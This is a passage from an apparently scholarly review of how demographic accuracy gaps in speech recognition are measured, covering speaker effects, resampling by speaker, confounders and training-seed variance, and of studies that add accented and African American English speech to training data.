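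The same arithmetic applies to small studies. Scott and colleagues found a ratio of 1.33 between the mean error rates of four African American and four white speakers. If speakers vary as much as in the bottom row, two groups of four will often have ratios anywhere from 0.57 to 1.74 even when there is no true difference between them.

### The LibriSpeech gender gap

Liu and colleagues then compared men and women on real recordings. They trained one recognizer on LibriSpeech and tested it on that corpus's two standard test sets, and trained another on a collection of voice commands.

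| Test set | Recordings | Speakers | Men's WER divided by women's, ordinary method | With speaker effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean | 2,620 | 40 | 0.86 (0.76–0.97) | 0.88 (0.67–1.14) |
| LibriSpeech test-other | 2,939 | 33 | 1.34 (1.23–1.46) | 1.28 (0.93–1.76) |
| Voice commands | 17,783 | 95 | 1.08 (0.99–1.20) | 1.15 (0.78–1.72) |

Under the ordinary method, the same recognizer is significantly better for men on one LibriSpeech set and for women on the other. When the speaker effect is included, both intervals contain 1, so the two results no longer conflict. The widths of those intervals imply a speaker standard deviation of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so the simulated setting with 42.6% false gaps was realistic. The interval for the voice commands is still very wide, even though they have six times as many recordings as either LibriSpeech set.

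These results do not show that speech recognition works equally well for men and women. Test-other has so few speakers that its data are consistent with anything from 7% fewer errors for men than for women to 76% more.

A newer recognizer gives the same pattern. Liu (2026), in *Measuring Fairness in Large Audio Language Models via Semantic-Aware Bias Estimation*, tested Qwen2-Audio, a language model that accepts speech, and found raw ratios of 0.72 on test-clean and 1.16 on test-other. Including the speaker effect changed them to 0.78 (0.60–1.01) and 1.13 (0.88–1.45), and allowing for wording as well moved both closer to 1. The agreement between two very different systems provides no new evidence about men and women as groups, because both systems transcribed the same few dozen people. The simplest explanation is that test-clean happens to include some women, and test-other some men, who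 are hard to transcribe.

### Resampling by speaker

A second method needs no assumption about bell curves. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data already in hand and observing how much the result changes. The ordinary version draws single recordings. Liu and Peng (2019), in *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap*, draw whole blocks of related recordings. For a gap between two groups, with each speaker as a block, the steps are:

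1. From the speakers in each group, draw at random as many speakers as the group has, allowing the same person to come up more than once.
2. Take all the recordings of each person drawn, twice if the person came up twice.
3. Compute both groups' error rates and the gap.
4. Repeat a thousand times or more. The range that holds the middle 95% of the gaps is the confidence interval.

In simulated comparisons of two recognizers, with strong correlation inside blocks of 30 recordings, the ordinary bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true difference only 41.2% of the time, compared with 95.9% for the block bootstrap. On two real collections of conversations and meetings, the block intervals were wider than the ordinary ones, by a factor of about 1.5 on one and 2 on the other. Lin and colleagues also favour resampling by speaker for this reason. Resampling by speaker works poorly with very few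 speakers, since resampling four people, for example, cannot reproduce the variety of a population.

*Modeling Dependent Structure for Utterances in ASR Evaluation* (Liu and Peng, 2022) reports an encouraging result for before-and-after comparisons. On LibriSpeech test-other, one recognizer had an error rate of 10.10%, with an interval of 9.66 to 10.53 when calculated by recording and 8.40 to 12.20 when calculated by speaker. A second recognizer's error rate was 1.97 points lower on the same recordings, and the interval for this improvement was only 1.44 to 2.63, even when calculated by speaker. People whose speech is hard for one system to recognize are usually hard for the other too, so subtracting one error rate from the other cancels much of the speaker effect.

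They also tried smaller blocks, treating a speaker's recordings as independent if the wording was different enough, which gave a narrower interval of 8.79 to 11.65. Assuming independence seems risky for studying gaps, because a speaker's accent stays the same when the wording changes.

The same cancellation makes it possible to measure a change in a gap more precisely. The simulated groups had 100 speakers each and a speaker standard deviation of 0.4. If a developer tested the old version on one set of people and the new version on another, the standard error of the change in the log ratio would be √(2 × 0.0040), or 0.089, and the ratio between the groups could change by up to 19% through chance alone. If the developer instead tested both versions on the same people, and the benefit of the new version varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error would fall to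 √(2 × (2/2500 + 0.01/100)), or about 0.042. Chance could then change the ratio by up to about 9%, so a relative gap that shrank from 50% to 45% would still be well within chance.

### How many speakers a test needs

Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, recommend computing an error rate for each speaker first and then averaging over the speakers in a group. This stops a few very active people from dominating the result, as they easily could among the Scottish volunteers in Common Voice. It also makes it simple to calculate how many speakers a test needs:

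n > 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

Here n is the number of speakers per group, σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers, and δ is the gap to be detected. The values z₁ and z₂ set how strict the test is and how likely it is to detect a real gap. Herron and colleagues assume a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 15 points, which they consider reasonable for Fair-Speech, Meta's corpus of voice commands. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, they get about 35 speakers per group. They describe the test as one-sided, but 35 is the figure for a two-sided test, and the formula gives 28 for a one-sided test.

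Because δ is squared, detecting a small gap takes far more speakers. With the two-sided test, a gap of 5 points takes about 140 speakers per group, and a gap of 2 points takes nearly 900. Narrow groups, such as young Black women who grew up speaking English, describe people's experience better than broad ones but contain fewer speakers, a dilemma that Herron and colleagues discuss at length.

They also suggest removing outliers, and they exclude speakers whose error rates are more than three standard deviations from the average. Some speakers in Fair-Speech have average error rates above 100%, which may well come from faulty recordings. But a fairness study is about the people a recognizer serves worst, and if the outliers belong mostly to one group, removing them shrinks that group's gap. A careful study would report the result with and without them.

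### Confounders

A speaker effect makes an estimate uncertain but leaves it right on average, whereas a confounder pushes it in one direction. Liu and colleagues showed the difference in another simulation without a true gap. They added a hypothetical factor, such as a poor microphone, that raised errors by about 11% in the recordings it affected, and varied how common it was in each group.

| Recordings affected in the two groups | Average ratio of WERs, ordinary method | False gaps, ordinary method | False gaps, factor included as a covariate |
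|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1.000 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 60% and 40% | 1.021 | 12.1% | 5.8% |
| 70% and 30% | 1.041 | 29.8% | 5.4% |
| 90% and 10% | 1.084 | 83.3% | 5.1% |

The factor did no harm when it was equally common in both groups, but when it was more common in one, the ordinary method showed a gap that came entirely from the microphones. Collecting more data of the same kind would only make this false gap look more certain. Adding the factor as a covariate removed the false gap completely, but only because the researchers knew which recordings the factor affected. Real corpora often lack this information.

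It is also not always clear what counts as a confounder. Herron and colleagues point out that if two groups use different words and grammar, a test that equalizes the text no longer measures the errors people meet in daily life. If a recognizer fails on "she happy", controlling for wording leaves out some of the gap that AAE speakers experience. Equalizing the text is appropriate for testing whether pronunciation causes errors, but not for measuring how well a product works.

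### Cassette tapes in Princeville

Recording quality has probably distorted some well-known results on African American English (AAE). In *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024) examined differences between places in CORAAL, the public collection of interviews with African American speakers. Recording quality is a confounder here because it affects error rates and differs between places with different dialects, but is not part of a dialect. Li and colleagues call this confounding by provenance.

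Li and colleagues cut the interviews into single utterances and ran OpenAI's Whisper on a test portion. Its error rate was 56% on the utterances from Princeville, North Carolina, but 25 to 27% on those from two places in Georgia where they expected the dialect to be similar. The Princeville interviews were on cassette, while the Georgia interviews were digital. The researchers then found a documentary, shot with professional equipment, in which Princeville residents talk about everyday topics. Whisper's error rate on 316 utterances from the film was 29.31%.

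This suggests that the tapes caused much of the trouble, but the comparison is rough. The 316 utterances may come from only a few residents, people may speak more carefully to a film crew, and film editors tend to keep clips that are easy to understand. Princeville's language also differs from that of the other places. When Li and colleagues trained small language models on the transcripts from each place, most of the models predicted the Princeville text especially poorly. A covariate for tape could not separate the effect of the tapes from that of the language, because the corpus has no digital interviews from Princeville to compare with the cassettes.

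The study tested no white speakers, so it can't show how much of the gap between Black and white speakers in the 2020 study was due to tape recording. The recording medium probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because Whisper also had a large gap on Fair-Speech, where everyone used a phone.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Whisper on part of CORAAL. On held-out recordings from the corpus, the average error rate fell from 34.35% to 27.15%. On the film it rose from 29.31% to 82.07%, which they had not expected and did not fully explain. They split the corpus by utterance, so the held-out recordings probably included people whose speech was also in the training data. A developer who tested only on CORAAL would have reported that adding AAE to the training data worked, even though the model had become nearly useless on other recordings of people from one of the same towns.

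Diversification projects are especially prone to this mistake because their new training and test data often come from the same collection effort, with the same app, room or tape recorder. A model can then improve on the test partly by adapting to those recording conditions.

### Fair-Speech with other traits held fixed

Groups can also differ in their mix of other traits. Veliche and colleagues applied the mixed-effects model to Fair-Speech, using a Meta recognizer trained on more than two million hours of social media video. In a model with one demographic label at a time, the error rate was 39% higher for men than for women (interval 26 to 53%) and 43% higher for people aged 31 to 45 than for those aged 18 to 22. Both differences were statistically significant even with a speaker effect included.

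Herron and colleagues doubted two gaps in the raw error rates. The rates were higher for speakers aged 31 to 45 than for those aged 46 to 65, but voices change little in middle age, so a recognizer has no obvious reason to do worse at 40 than at 50. The raw gap between men and women was also far larger than in comparable studies. They suspected that the groups differed in other ways, so they tested Whisper and two versions of wav2vec and compared only groups that shared every recorded trait except one. For example, they compared Black women with Black men of the same age band, income and first language.

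The average gaps by age and gender disappeared, but the gap between Black and white speakers remained. Most of the Black speakers' recordings came from men, so the raw comparison of men and women had partly been a comparison of ethnic groups. Similarly, non-native speakers had seemed to do slightly better than native ones because, among native speakers of English, only Black speakers had consistently higher error rates than other groups.

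These conclusions are limited because matching on every trait leaves few people in each comparison. Women did much worse than men in some combinations of traits and much better in others, and real differences in opposite directions can average to zero. The result for Black and white speakers is stronger because it held despite the same loss of data.

The two analyses together show that including a speaker effect does not protect against confounding. The speaker effect appropriately widened the interval around the estimated gender gap, but the estimate itself was still wrong.

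Veliche and colleagues' results also show how much the choice of average can matter. With all words pooled, their recognizer had an error rate of 4.90% for Black speakers and 4.03% for white speakers, a relative gap of 22%. In their mixed-effects model, the rate for Black speakers was nearly twice the rate for white speakers. The paper does not explain why the two methods differ so much. One possible reason is that pooling counts every word equally, so a few white speakers with very inaccurate transcripts could substantially raise the rate for their group, whereas the model describes a typical speaker. Similarly, the pooled rates for native and non-native speakers were almost equal, at 4.66% and 4.71%, but the model estimated 18% fewer errors for non-native speakers.

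Veliche and colleagues compared all 21 pairs of Fair-Speech's seven ethnic groups. If no groups differed, we would still expect about one of the 21 tests to be significant at the 5% level. Nine were, including all six that involve Black speakers, so chance is a poor explanation for the overall pattern, though it could account for one of the weaker results. Lin and colleagues recommend the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure for such cases. It limits the share of reported differences that are false by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

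### Training the same model again

So far the recognizer has stayed the same and only the test speakers have varied. But a before-and-after comparison involves training a new model, and training is partly random. For example, a program shuffles the recordings into a random order set by a number called the seed. Developers usually train once and report the result.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, measured how much this matters. They fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, which connects a speech encoder to a language model, on 460 hours of LibriSpeech with six seeds, keeping the data and starting point the same. For comparison, they also varied how strongly the model compresses audio before passing it to the language model, from 168 units per ten seconds of speech down to 63. They expected heavy compression to hurt most on speech the model already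 handled badly.

The ethnicity gap on Fair-Speech was measured as the highest group's error rate minus the lowest group's, divided by the overall rate. In a balanced set of nine runs, with three seeds at each of three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in this gap and compression for 8.3%. Black speakers had the highest error rate, and it varied by 4.68 points across six seeds, while the ordinary confidence interval for a single run was only 1.76 points wide. For the gender and age gaps, however, compression explained about 90% of the variation.

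The usual checks during training would not have revealed the problem, because the six models' error rates on held-out LibriSpeech audiobook recordings were within 0.04 points of one another. On Common Voice, which includes voices unlike those in the training data, their error rates ranged over 8.57 points, and the model that did best on LibriSpeech did worst.

Larger and more varied training data made the seed less important. Ginjala and colleagues repeated the experiment with 960 hours of speech, adding 500 hours of LibriSpeech's more difficult recordings to the original 460. Changing the seed had moved the results more than changing the compression did in 23 of 30 combinations of trait and measure at 460 hours, but in only 6 at 960 hours. For the ethnicity gap, the seed's effect fell from 2.8 times that of compression to roughly the same size. A stronger effect of compression would also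 lower these ratios, so they don't show exactly how much steadier training became. The added recordings increased both the variety and the volume of the data, so the experiment could not separate their effects. Volume alone seems an unlikely explanation, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clean speech had increased the variation between seeds.

Ginjala and colleagues calculate that two models, each trained once on the 460 hours, must differ by more than 0.30 on the paper's measure before the difference exceeds what changing the random seed can produce. At an overall error rate of 10%, this means the gap between the best and worst served groups must change by more than 3 percentage points. Averaging five runs of each version would lower the threshold to about 0.13. These figures are rough because they rest on six runs, one family of models and a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only part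 of the network. Results may vary more when models are trained from scratch, which adds further randomness.

They write that they could not resample by speaker on Fair-Speech because it provides no speaker identifier. However, Meta's corpus page, *Fair-speech dataset for assistant domains*, says that participants have "unique numbers", and other researchers have computed error rates by speaker. Anyone planning such an analysis would need to check that their copy links recordings to speakers.

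### What a before-and-after comparison must report

A study of diversification should test the speech recognizer before and after its training data is diversified, using the same speakers both times. None of them should have contributed to either training set, and the study should state how many speakers are in each group. It should report each group's error rate before and after, so that readers can work out the absolute and relative gaps. It should describe how each group was recorded and include at least one test set from a source that supplied none of the new training data.

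Judging whether a gap has closed requires a confidence interval for the change in the gap, computed by resampling speakers. Testing the gap separately before and after adding the new data can mislead. Suppose one group's error rate is 1.30 times the other's before the new data, with an interval of 1.02 to 1.66, and 1.25 times afterwards, with an interval of 0.98 to 1.59. The first gap is statistically significant and the second is not, even though the ratio fell by only 0.05.

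Developers should train each version several times with different seeds and publish the gap from every run. Where that is too expensive, as it will be for the largest models, they can state that the result comes from a single run and avoid interpreting small changes. They should also name the main comparison in advance, because with enough groups and measures, some gap will narrow by chance.

A single fairness score is a poor substitute for these figures. *ASR-FAIRBENCH* (Rai, Rahangdale and colleagues, 2025) describes a public leaderboard that applies a mixed-effects Poisson model to a tenth of Fair-Speech. Its formula gives the best served group 100 points and the worst served group zero, however small or large the gap, and then averages over the groups. With two groups, a gap of 1% and a gap of 100% therefore get the same score before any adjustment. The leaderboard then lowers the score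 if a gap is statistically significant, with a larger reduction for stronger evidence, so testing the same recognizer on more people can make it look less fair. A developer could halve a gap and see little change in the score.

A developer who claims that a gap has closed has to show that any remaining difference is small, and a non-significant result does not show this. One way is to choose a margin beforehand, such as 10%, and require the whole confidence interval to lie within it. If speakers vary as much as they seem to in LibriSpeech, with a standard deviation of at least 0.4, meeting this requirement takes more than 135 people in each group, even when the measured error rates are identical and each person records for hours.

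## Adding accents and dialects

An accent is a way of pronouncing a language, whereas a dialect also has its own grammar and vocabulary. Someone from Glasgow who reads a contract aloud has a Scottish accent but is speaking standard English. A speaker of African American English (AAE) who says "she happy" is using dialect grammar. Accent and dialect cause problems in different parts of a recognizer, so recordings that help with one may do little for the other.

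### Where accent and dialect cause trouble

An older recognizer, with its separate parts, searches for the text that gives the highest value of

P(audio | text) × P(text)

The acoustic model and the pronunciation dictionary give the first factor, the probability of these sounds if the person said that text. The language model gives the second, the probability of the text before any sound arrives. An unfamiliar accent lowers the first factor for the correct words, and unfamiliar grammar lowers the second.

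Suppose a speaker says "she happy", and the sounds fit those words four times as well as they fit "she's happy". If the language model assigns "she's happy" fifty times the probability, multiplying the two scores favours the wrong text by 12.5 to 1. Better acoustic training might raise the acoustic advantage from four times to ten, but the recognizer would still write "she's happy".

End-to-end systems have no separate language model to replace, but Aksënova, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accented Speech Recognition* that these systems learn an implicit one from their transcripts, and dialect grammar causes problems for that too.

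AAE is also scarce in written text. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 count in which it made up 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in open collections used to pretrain language models. Common quality filters also removed it more often than mainstream American English. This matters more now that developers build speech recognizers on top of large language models.

### Early experiments with accented English

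In *Artie Bias Corpus* (2020), Meyer, Rauchenstein and colleagues ran one of the first public tests of diversification that measured recognition of two accents before and after the added training. They started with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open speech recognizer, which was trained mostly on American phone calls and audiobooks. They fine-tuned it on 62,718 clips from Common Voice, a corpus of sentences read by volunteers. They then fine-tuned separate copies of that model on one group each, including 4,527 clips with Indian accents and 24,788 with US accents. If the clips averaged five seconds, as the test clips did, the first stage used nearly 90 hours of speech and the Indian-accent clips added about six.

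The test had 264 Indian and 558 American clips. The researchers counted wrong letters (character error rate) instead of wrong words (word error rate, or WER), so their figures are not comparable with those of other studies.

| Version of DeepSpeech | Indian accents | US accents | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 40.50% | 21.50% | 19.0 points | 88% |
| Fine-tuned on Common Voice | 34.45% | 19.96% | 14.5 points | 73% |
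| Then on Indian accents | 32.77% | 19.44% | 13.3 points | 69% |
| Then on US accents | 33.48% | 18.90% | 14.6 points | 77% |
| Then on accents from England | 33.90% | 19.33% | 14.6 points | 75% |

Both gaps narrowed, and accuracy for the American speakers did not fall. But most of the narrowing came from the first stage, in which only about 7% of the clips had an Indian label. Common Voice also differs from phone calls and audiobooks in its microphones and background noise, and the researchers ran the first stage partly to adapt the model to those conditions. Some of the gain for Indian speakers may therefore have had little to do with accent.

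The second stage supports this suspicion. Indian clips lowered the Indian error rate by 1.7 points, but American clips lowered it by 1.0, so more than half of the benefit might have come from further training on any Common Voice speech. However, the American set was over five times as large, which biases the comparison against the Indian clips. Meyer and colleagues give no speaker counts, so readers can't calculate how much these differences of a point or less would vary with other speakers.

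They also warn that fine-tuning created a gender bias. The first stage lowered the error rate from 27.40% to 23.70% for men and from 30.14% to 27.25% for women, so the absolute gap grew from 2.7 to 3.6 points. The gap was not statistically significant before fine-tuning (p = 0.061) but was afterwards (p = 0.042). Those p-values are nearly the same and do not show that the gap changed. The warning is still reasonable, because more of the labelled training clips came from men than from women, and a corpus with a wider range of accents can easily be unbalanced in another way.

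Two years later, Aksënova and colleagues at Google added about 45 hours of accented speech from public sources to the fine-tuning data of a pretrained recognizer. The WER on accented speech fell from 28.8% to 20.4%, while the WER on short queries from Google's users stayed at 6.7%. The gap between the two tests narrowed from 22.1 to 13.7 points, or from 330% to 204% in relative terms. This result is good evidence that a small amount of new speech can help one group without harming performance elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about accents, because the two tests also differ in what people said and how they recorded it. The researchers call the added speech "in-domain", which suggests that it resembled the accented test recordings in more than accent.

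The same researchers tried adding untranscribed speech, comparing a recognizer with no pretraining to one pretrained on YouTube audio and then trained further on some transcribed YouTube speech. They did not choose the audio for its accents. On recordings of speakers of 200 native languages reading the same English passage, WER fell by half, from 8.2% to 4.0%. On interviews from CORAAL, the public collection of AAE speech, it fell by 16 to 29%, depending on the city. The gain was larger where only pronunciation varied, as one would expect if audio without AAE transcripts helps more with accent than with dialect. However, interviews are also harder to transcribe than read passages for reasons unrelated to dialect. The results include no standard American speakers, so these experiments show improvement but can't show whether the gap narrowed.

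Google also tried adding synthetic speech to the pretraining data. A program turned about 100 million pieces of text into some 100,000 hours of audio, using voices modelled on audiobook readers. This lowered the WER by 0.7 points each on interviews from Atlanta and Washington, but raised it by 0.4 points on those from Princeville, North Carolina, whose speakers use the most AAE features. Changes this small could come from the randomness of training. Still, audiobook voices provide no AAE pronunciation, and ordinary written text contains little AAE grammar.

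### African accents of English

The largest reported gains come from a corpus of English spoken in Africa. *AfriSpeech-200* (2023) describes 200 hours of speech from 13 countries with 120 accents, much of it clinical. The researchers fine-tuned XLSR-53, a version of wav2vec pretrained on many languages. Fine-tuning on general speech reduced WER by 53.4% relative to the pretrained version, compared with 52.6% for clinical speech and 49.1% for both. These reductions are for African speakers only, so they don't show how the recognizer's accuracy changed for anyone else.

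Before fine-tuning, the open models with the most varied training data did best on African speech. Versions of wav2vec 2.0 trained only on LibriSpeech audiobooks did much worse than versions trained on several corpora or languages. This is consistent with diversification helping, but the more varied training sets were usually larger as well.

Accents can vary greatly within a country and even more across a continent. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) compared recent recognizers on African-accented English. Average WERs were as low as 12 to 18% for Kenyan and Ugandan speakers but above 25% on many systems for West and North African speakers. Across accent groups, WERs ranged from 17.6% to 26.4% for Microsoft's Azure and from 9.4% to 32.6% for Parakeet, an open Nvidia model. Adding "African English" recorded in Nairobi might therefore help speakers in Lagos very little. The researchers attribute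 the differences to training that ignores accent, but this remains a hypothesis because they compared finished systems without retraining any.

AfriSpeech-200 can be used to test whether a model generalizes to new accents, because its test portion contains 41 accents that are absent from the training data. *AccentFold* (2024) fine-tuned a separate model for each of these target accents, using recordings from a chosen set of other accents. The amount of training speech varied by target, so a comparison between two targets reflects both the quantity of data and its similarity to the target accent.

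In the 2025 comparison, errors came from what people said as well as from their accents. Most models had WERs above 40% on African names, numbers and spoken financial commands. A recognizer can get a name wrong even when the speaker's accent is familiar, because it gives a low probability to names that were rare in its training transcripts. Recording more people reading Wikipedia sentences would not fix this unless the sentences included such names.

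### African American and Southern speech

Results for African American English (AAE) are less consistent. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning Whisper somewhat improved its transcription of AAE. They tested no white speakers, so the result doesn't show whether fine-tuning narrowed any gap in accuracy between AAE speakers and white speakers.

A larger experiment used a related dialect. Coats (2026), in *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings*, fine-tuned six sizes of Whisper on interviews that fieldworkers recorded across the southern United States between 1969 and 1983. The corpus has 344 hours of speech from 139 speakers. Coats tested each model on held-out parts of the same interviews, on part of CORAAL, and on sentences read by Southerners for Common Voice. These are the WERs before and after fine-tuning for four of the sizes:

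| Whisper model | Southern interviews | CORAAL interviews | Sentences read by Southerners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 41.9% → 25.7% | 48.0% → 43.2% | 25.3% → 21.1% |
| Small | 22.6% → 14.3% | 27.1% → 25.5% | 7.6% → 9.2% |
| Medium | 20.2% → 12.5% | 28.0% → 20.8% | 5.5% → 7.2% |
| Large-v3 | 18.5% → 11.8% | 23.0% → 19.1% | 5.1% → 6.5% |

The gain on CORAAL suggests that training on one dialect can help speakers of another. Coats points out that Southern English and AAE share a history and several vowel patterns. But the AAE speakers gained less than the Southern interviewees. With the largest model, the absolute gap between the two collections grew from 4.5 to 7.3 points and the relative gap from 24% to 62%. Coats divided the recordings by segment and not by speaker, so people in the Southern test were probably also in the training data, which would inflate the Southern gain. None of the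 three tests includes speakers of standard American English, so the experiment can't show whether the gap with them narrowed.

Part of the improvement also comes from learning the transcribers' conventions. In one example, the reference transcript keeps an opening "Mm-kay", an "um" and a repeated "to". The original Whisper wrote "Okay" for "Mm-kay" and omitted the "um" and the repeated "to". These three errors in 14 words give a WER of 21%, although the meaning is intact. The fine-tuned version kept all three. CORAAL's transcripts are also close to verbatim, so the gain there may partly have the same cause. Fine-tuning also corrected some real recognition errors, such as "I don't" where the speaker had answered "Iodine". The fine-tuned model also kept "growed", which the original changed to "grew".

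The archive is a sample of 64 interviewees, so the 139 speakers must include interviewers and other people present. The transcripts include the interviewers' questions, and some of the fall in WER comes from those questions.

Five of the six models became worse at transcribing read sentences. Those readers were Southerners too, so harm to people with other accents can't explain the loss. Coats attributes it to the mismatch between old conversations and clean read speech. Google's recognizer lost no accuracy on short queries when its developers mixed 45 hours of accented speech into other training data, whereas Whisper was fine-tuned on a single archive. Mixing the data may have made the difference, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to prove it.

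The corpus that should settle the question for AAE comes from Project Elevate Black Voices, a collaboration between Howard University and Google. Neither institution appears to have published error rates for a model trained on it. Google planned to use the recordings to improve its existing products, according to JBHE's *Howard University and Google Team Up to Improve AI Speech Recognition*, but it could do that without publishing any figures.

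The closest thing to a result is an abstract, *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, by three Howard researchers, Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026). Washington also co-leads the project with Google. The researchers transcribed over 200 hours of AAE speakers answering questions and are fine-tuning models on the recordings. They report "reductions in WER" but give no numbers, describe the work as ongoing and do not name the corpus. Three years after the project was announced, no one has published a measurement of whether it helped the people it recorded or narrowed the gap between Black and white speakers.

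### Pronunciation and grammar in AAE errors

To decide what to record next, a developer needs to know which features of AAE cause the errors. The 2020 study of five systems attributed the gap mainly to pronunciation, because the gap persisted when Black and white speakers said identical phrases. The results of recent studies on particular features seem to conflict.

Scott and colleagues favour pronunciation as the explanation. Besides the African American and white speakers from Washington State, they tested four commercial systems on four ChicanX (Mexican American) speakers and four speakers from the Yakama Nation. The average WER was 23% for the ChicanX speakers and 21% for the Yakama speakers. Each person read words inside a fixed sentence, such as "write caught today".

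The researchers marked where speakers used any of 11 features of pronunciation and checked whether errors occurred in the same places. They singled out two features involving vowels. Many Americans pronounce "cot" and "caught" alike, and a recognizer trained mostly on them may write "cot" when a speaker who distinguishes the two says "caught". Other speakers pronounce "pin" and "pen" alike. Scott and colleagues conclude that such vowel differences drive the extra errors for African American speakers. They published error counts for these two features and for cluster reduction, the shortening of "test" to "tes'":

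| System | WER, African American | WER, white | African American errors at one of the three features | White errors at one of the three features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 24% | 14% | 13 of 1,854 | 10 of 1,218 |
| Amazon | 9% | 7% | 3 of 681 | 1 of 593 |
| Google | 26% | 16% | 11 of 2,075 | 7 of 1,340 |
| IBM | 21% | 21% | 9 of 1,695 | 8 of 1,800 |

These counts do not support the conclusion. Across the four systems, the three features coincided with 36 of 6,305 errors for African American speakers and 26 of 4,951 for white speakers, between 0.5% and 0.6% for each group. They coincided with only ten of the 1,354 additional errors for African American speakers. Something else must account for nearly all of the difference, perhaps other aspects of pronunciation or just the individual voices of eight people.

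Scott and colleagues also compared sounds instead of words. They checked the standard pronunciation of each word a system wrote against a linguist's record of the speaker's pronunciation. The resulting phonetic error rate was 42 to 54% lower than the WER, and they take this as confirmation that acoustic modelling is the main source of bias. But as they acknowledge, scoring by sounds would lower the rate whatever had caused the errors. Writing "tess" for "test", for example, gets the whole word wrong but only one of its four sounds.

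A more basic limit of the design is that everybody reads the same sentence, so grammar cannot vary. The study could therefore show that pronunciation matters, but it could not test whether grammar matters more.

In their 2026 study of AAE errors, Mojarad and Tang compared pronunciation and grammar directly. They ran 10,036 utterances by 223 CORAAL speakers through five open recognizers. The pronunciation feature they examined was cluster reduction, and the grammatical feature was the null copula, the absence of "is" or "are" in sentences such as "they walking too fast". They used mixed-effects regression with a speaker effect to compare utterances with and without each feature.

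When speakers left out "is" or "are", WER was 9.7 to 13.6 points higher, depending on the recognizer. Cluster reduction was associated with an increase of at most 3.2 points, and for four of the five recognizers the increase disappeared when the researchers counted each utterance only once. However, the odds of transcribing the shortened word itself exactly were 1.2 to 2.2 times as high when the speaker pronounced the whole cluster. When both features occurred together, their effects roughly added up, with no sign that either made the other worse.

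Mojarad and Tang's earlier paper, *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025), gave a similar estimate for pronunciation, using 34 hours of interviews with 68 people in Washington, DC. Cluster reduction added about 3 points to the WER, and pronouncing "-ing" as "-in'" added 3 to 4.

Other research supports the view that grammar matters. Ngueajio and Washington (2022), in *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?*, summarize a 2020 experiment on the habitual "be" of AAE, as in "she be working" (she usually works). The experimenters compared 376 examples of the habitual "be" with 2,974 ordinary uses of "be". Two recognizers made more errors on the habitual form and on the words around it. "Be comin'" could turn into "became", which changes the tense and the meaning.

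### Why the studies disagree

The 2026 comparison probably underestimates the effect of pronunciation. Mojarad and Tang checked the null copula by hand, but for cluster reduction they used software to detect whether a speaker pronounced the final consonant. Its labels matched one human annotator's on 64% of words and the other's on 41%, and the two annotators agreed on only 60%. Wrong labels put some full pronunciations among the shortened ones and vice versa, which makes the two categories look more alike. If a third of the labels in each category were wrong, a true difference of 9 points would appear as 3.

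The estimate for grammar may be too high, because old recordings could account for part of it. The researchers warn that the null copula is confounded with where and when the interviews took place, and their statistical models did not adjust for this. Utterances in CORAAL are also short, and adding "is" to a five-word utterance raises its WER by 20 points. The researchers did not check what each system wrote where "is" or "are" was missing, so it is unclear how often such insertions caused the higher error rates.

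Some of the pronunciation errors were accurate transcriptions of how the speaker pronounced the word. Wav2vec 2.0, which transcribes speech letter by letter, often wrote "tes" or "dat" when that is what the speaker said. This counted as an error because CORAAL uses standard spelling. The researchers noticed it when looking through the output but did not measure how common it was.

The studies also differ in what they measure. Mojarad and Tang compared AAE speakers with other AAE speakers or with themselves, so their comparisons could not show the effect of vowels and rhythms that all these speakers share. Their results show how much a feature harms recognition when it occurs. The gap between Black and white speakers also depends on how often the feature occurs.

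A feature's effect on the overall WER depends on how often it occurs. Suppose one utterance in five has a null copula, which is surely a high estimate, and each instance raises the WER by 12 points. That adds 2.4 points overall. If every utterance also has a shortened cluster that raises the WER by 3.2 points, the two features together add 5.6 points, compared with a gap of 16 points in the 2020 study. The systems and speakers differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the two features are unlikely to explain even half of the gap. Other grammar, vowels, rhythm and recording quality must account for the rest.

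*Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English* (2024) tested pretrained models whose only transcribed training speech was 100 hours of LibriSpeech, and found higher error rates on utterances with more features of African American English (AAE). People who use more AAE grammar in a sentence may well use more AAE pronunciation too, so counting all the features together does not help to show whether grammar or pronunciation explains the errors.

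The evidence suggests that pronunciation is the larger source of the overall gap, because the gap remains when speakers say the same words. Grammar seems to matter more in sentences where it differs from the standard. The balance may not be the same for other dialects, but Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study of Newcastle English that found a similar pattern. In that study, pronunciation accounted for most of the errors, and local words and grammar also contributed.

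### What to record

Scott and colleagues recommend collecting enough examples of each pronunciation, while Mojarad and Tang recommend giving priority to grammar. These goals call for different recordings. For pronunciation, read speech is often good enough and is much cheaper. A developer can write sentences full of words like "caught", "pen" and "test" and have many people from different places read them. Collecting natural examples of the null copula, as in "she happy", requires spontaneous speech from people who feel free to talk as they do at home, and transcribers who won't correct it to "she is happy".

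Adding more of the same kind of speech may not be enough. Mojarad and Tang tested five recognizers, including two versions of one system, trained on 250 hours and 2,500 hours of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos. The overall WER on their AAE utterances was 56.4% with the smaller training set and 55.3% with the larger one. The penalty for a null copula (a missing "is" or "are") was 9.7 points with the smaller set and 13.6 with the larger. The researchers did not test whether the penalties really differed, but there is no sign of a reduction. It would be useful to know how often the added 2,250 hours included null copulas, because if they almost never did, the system had almost no new examples to learn from.

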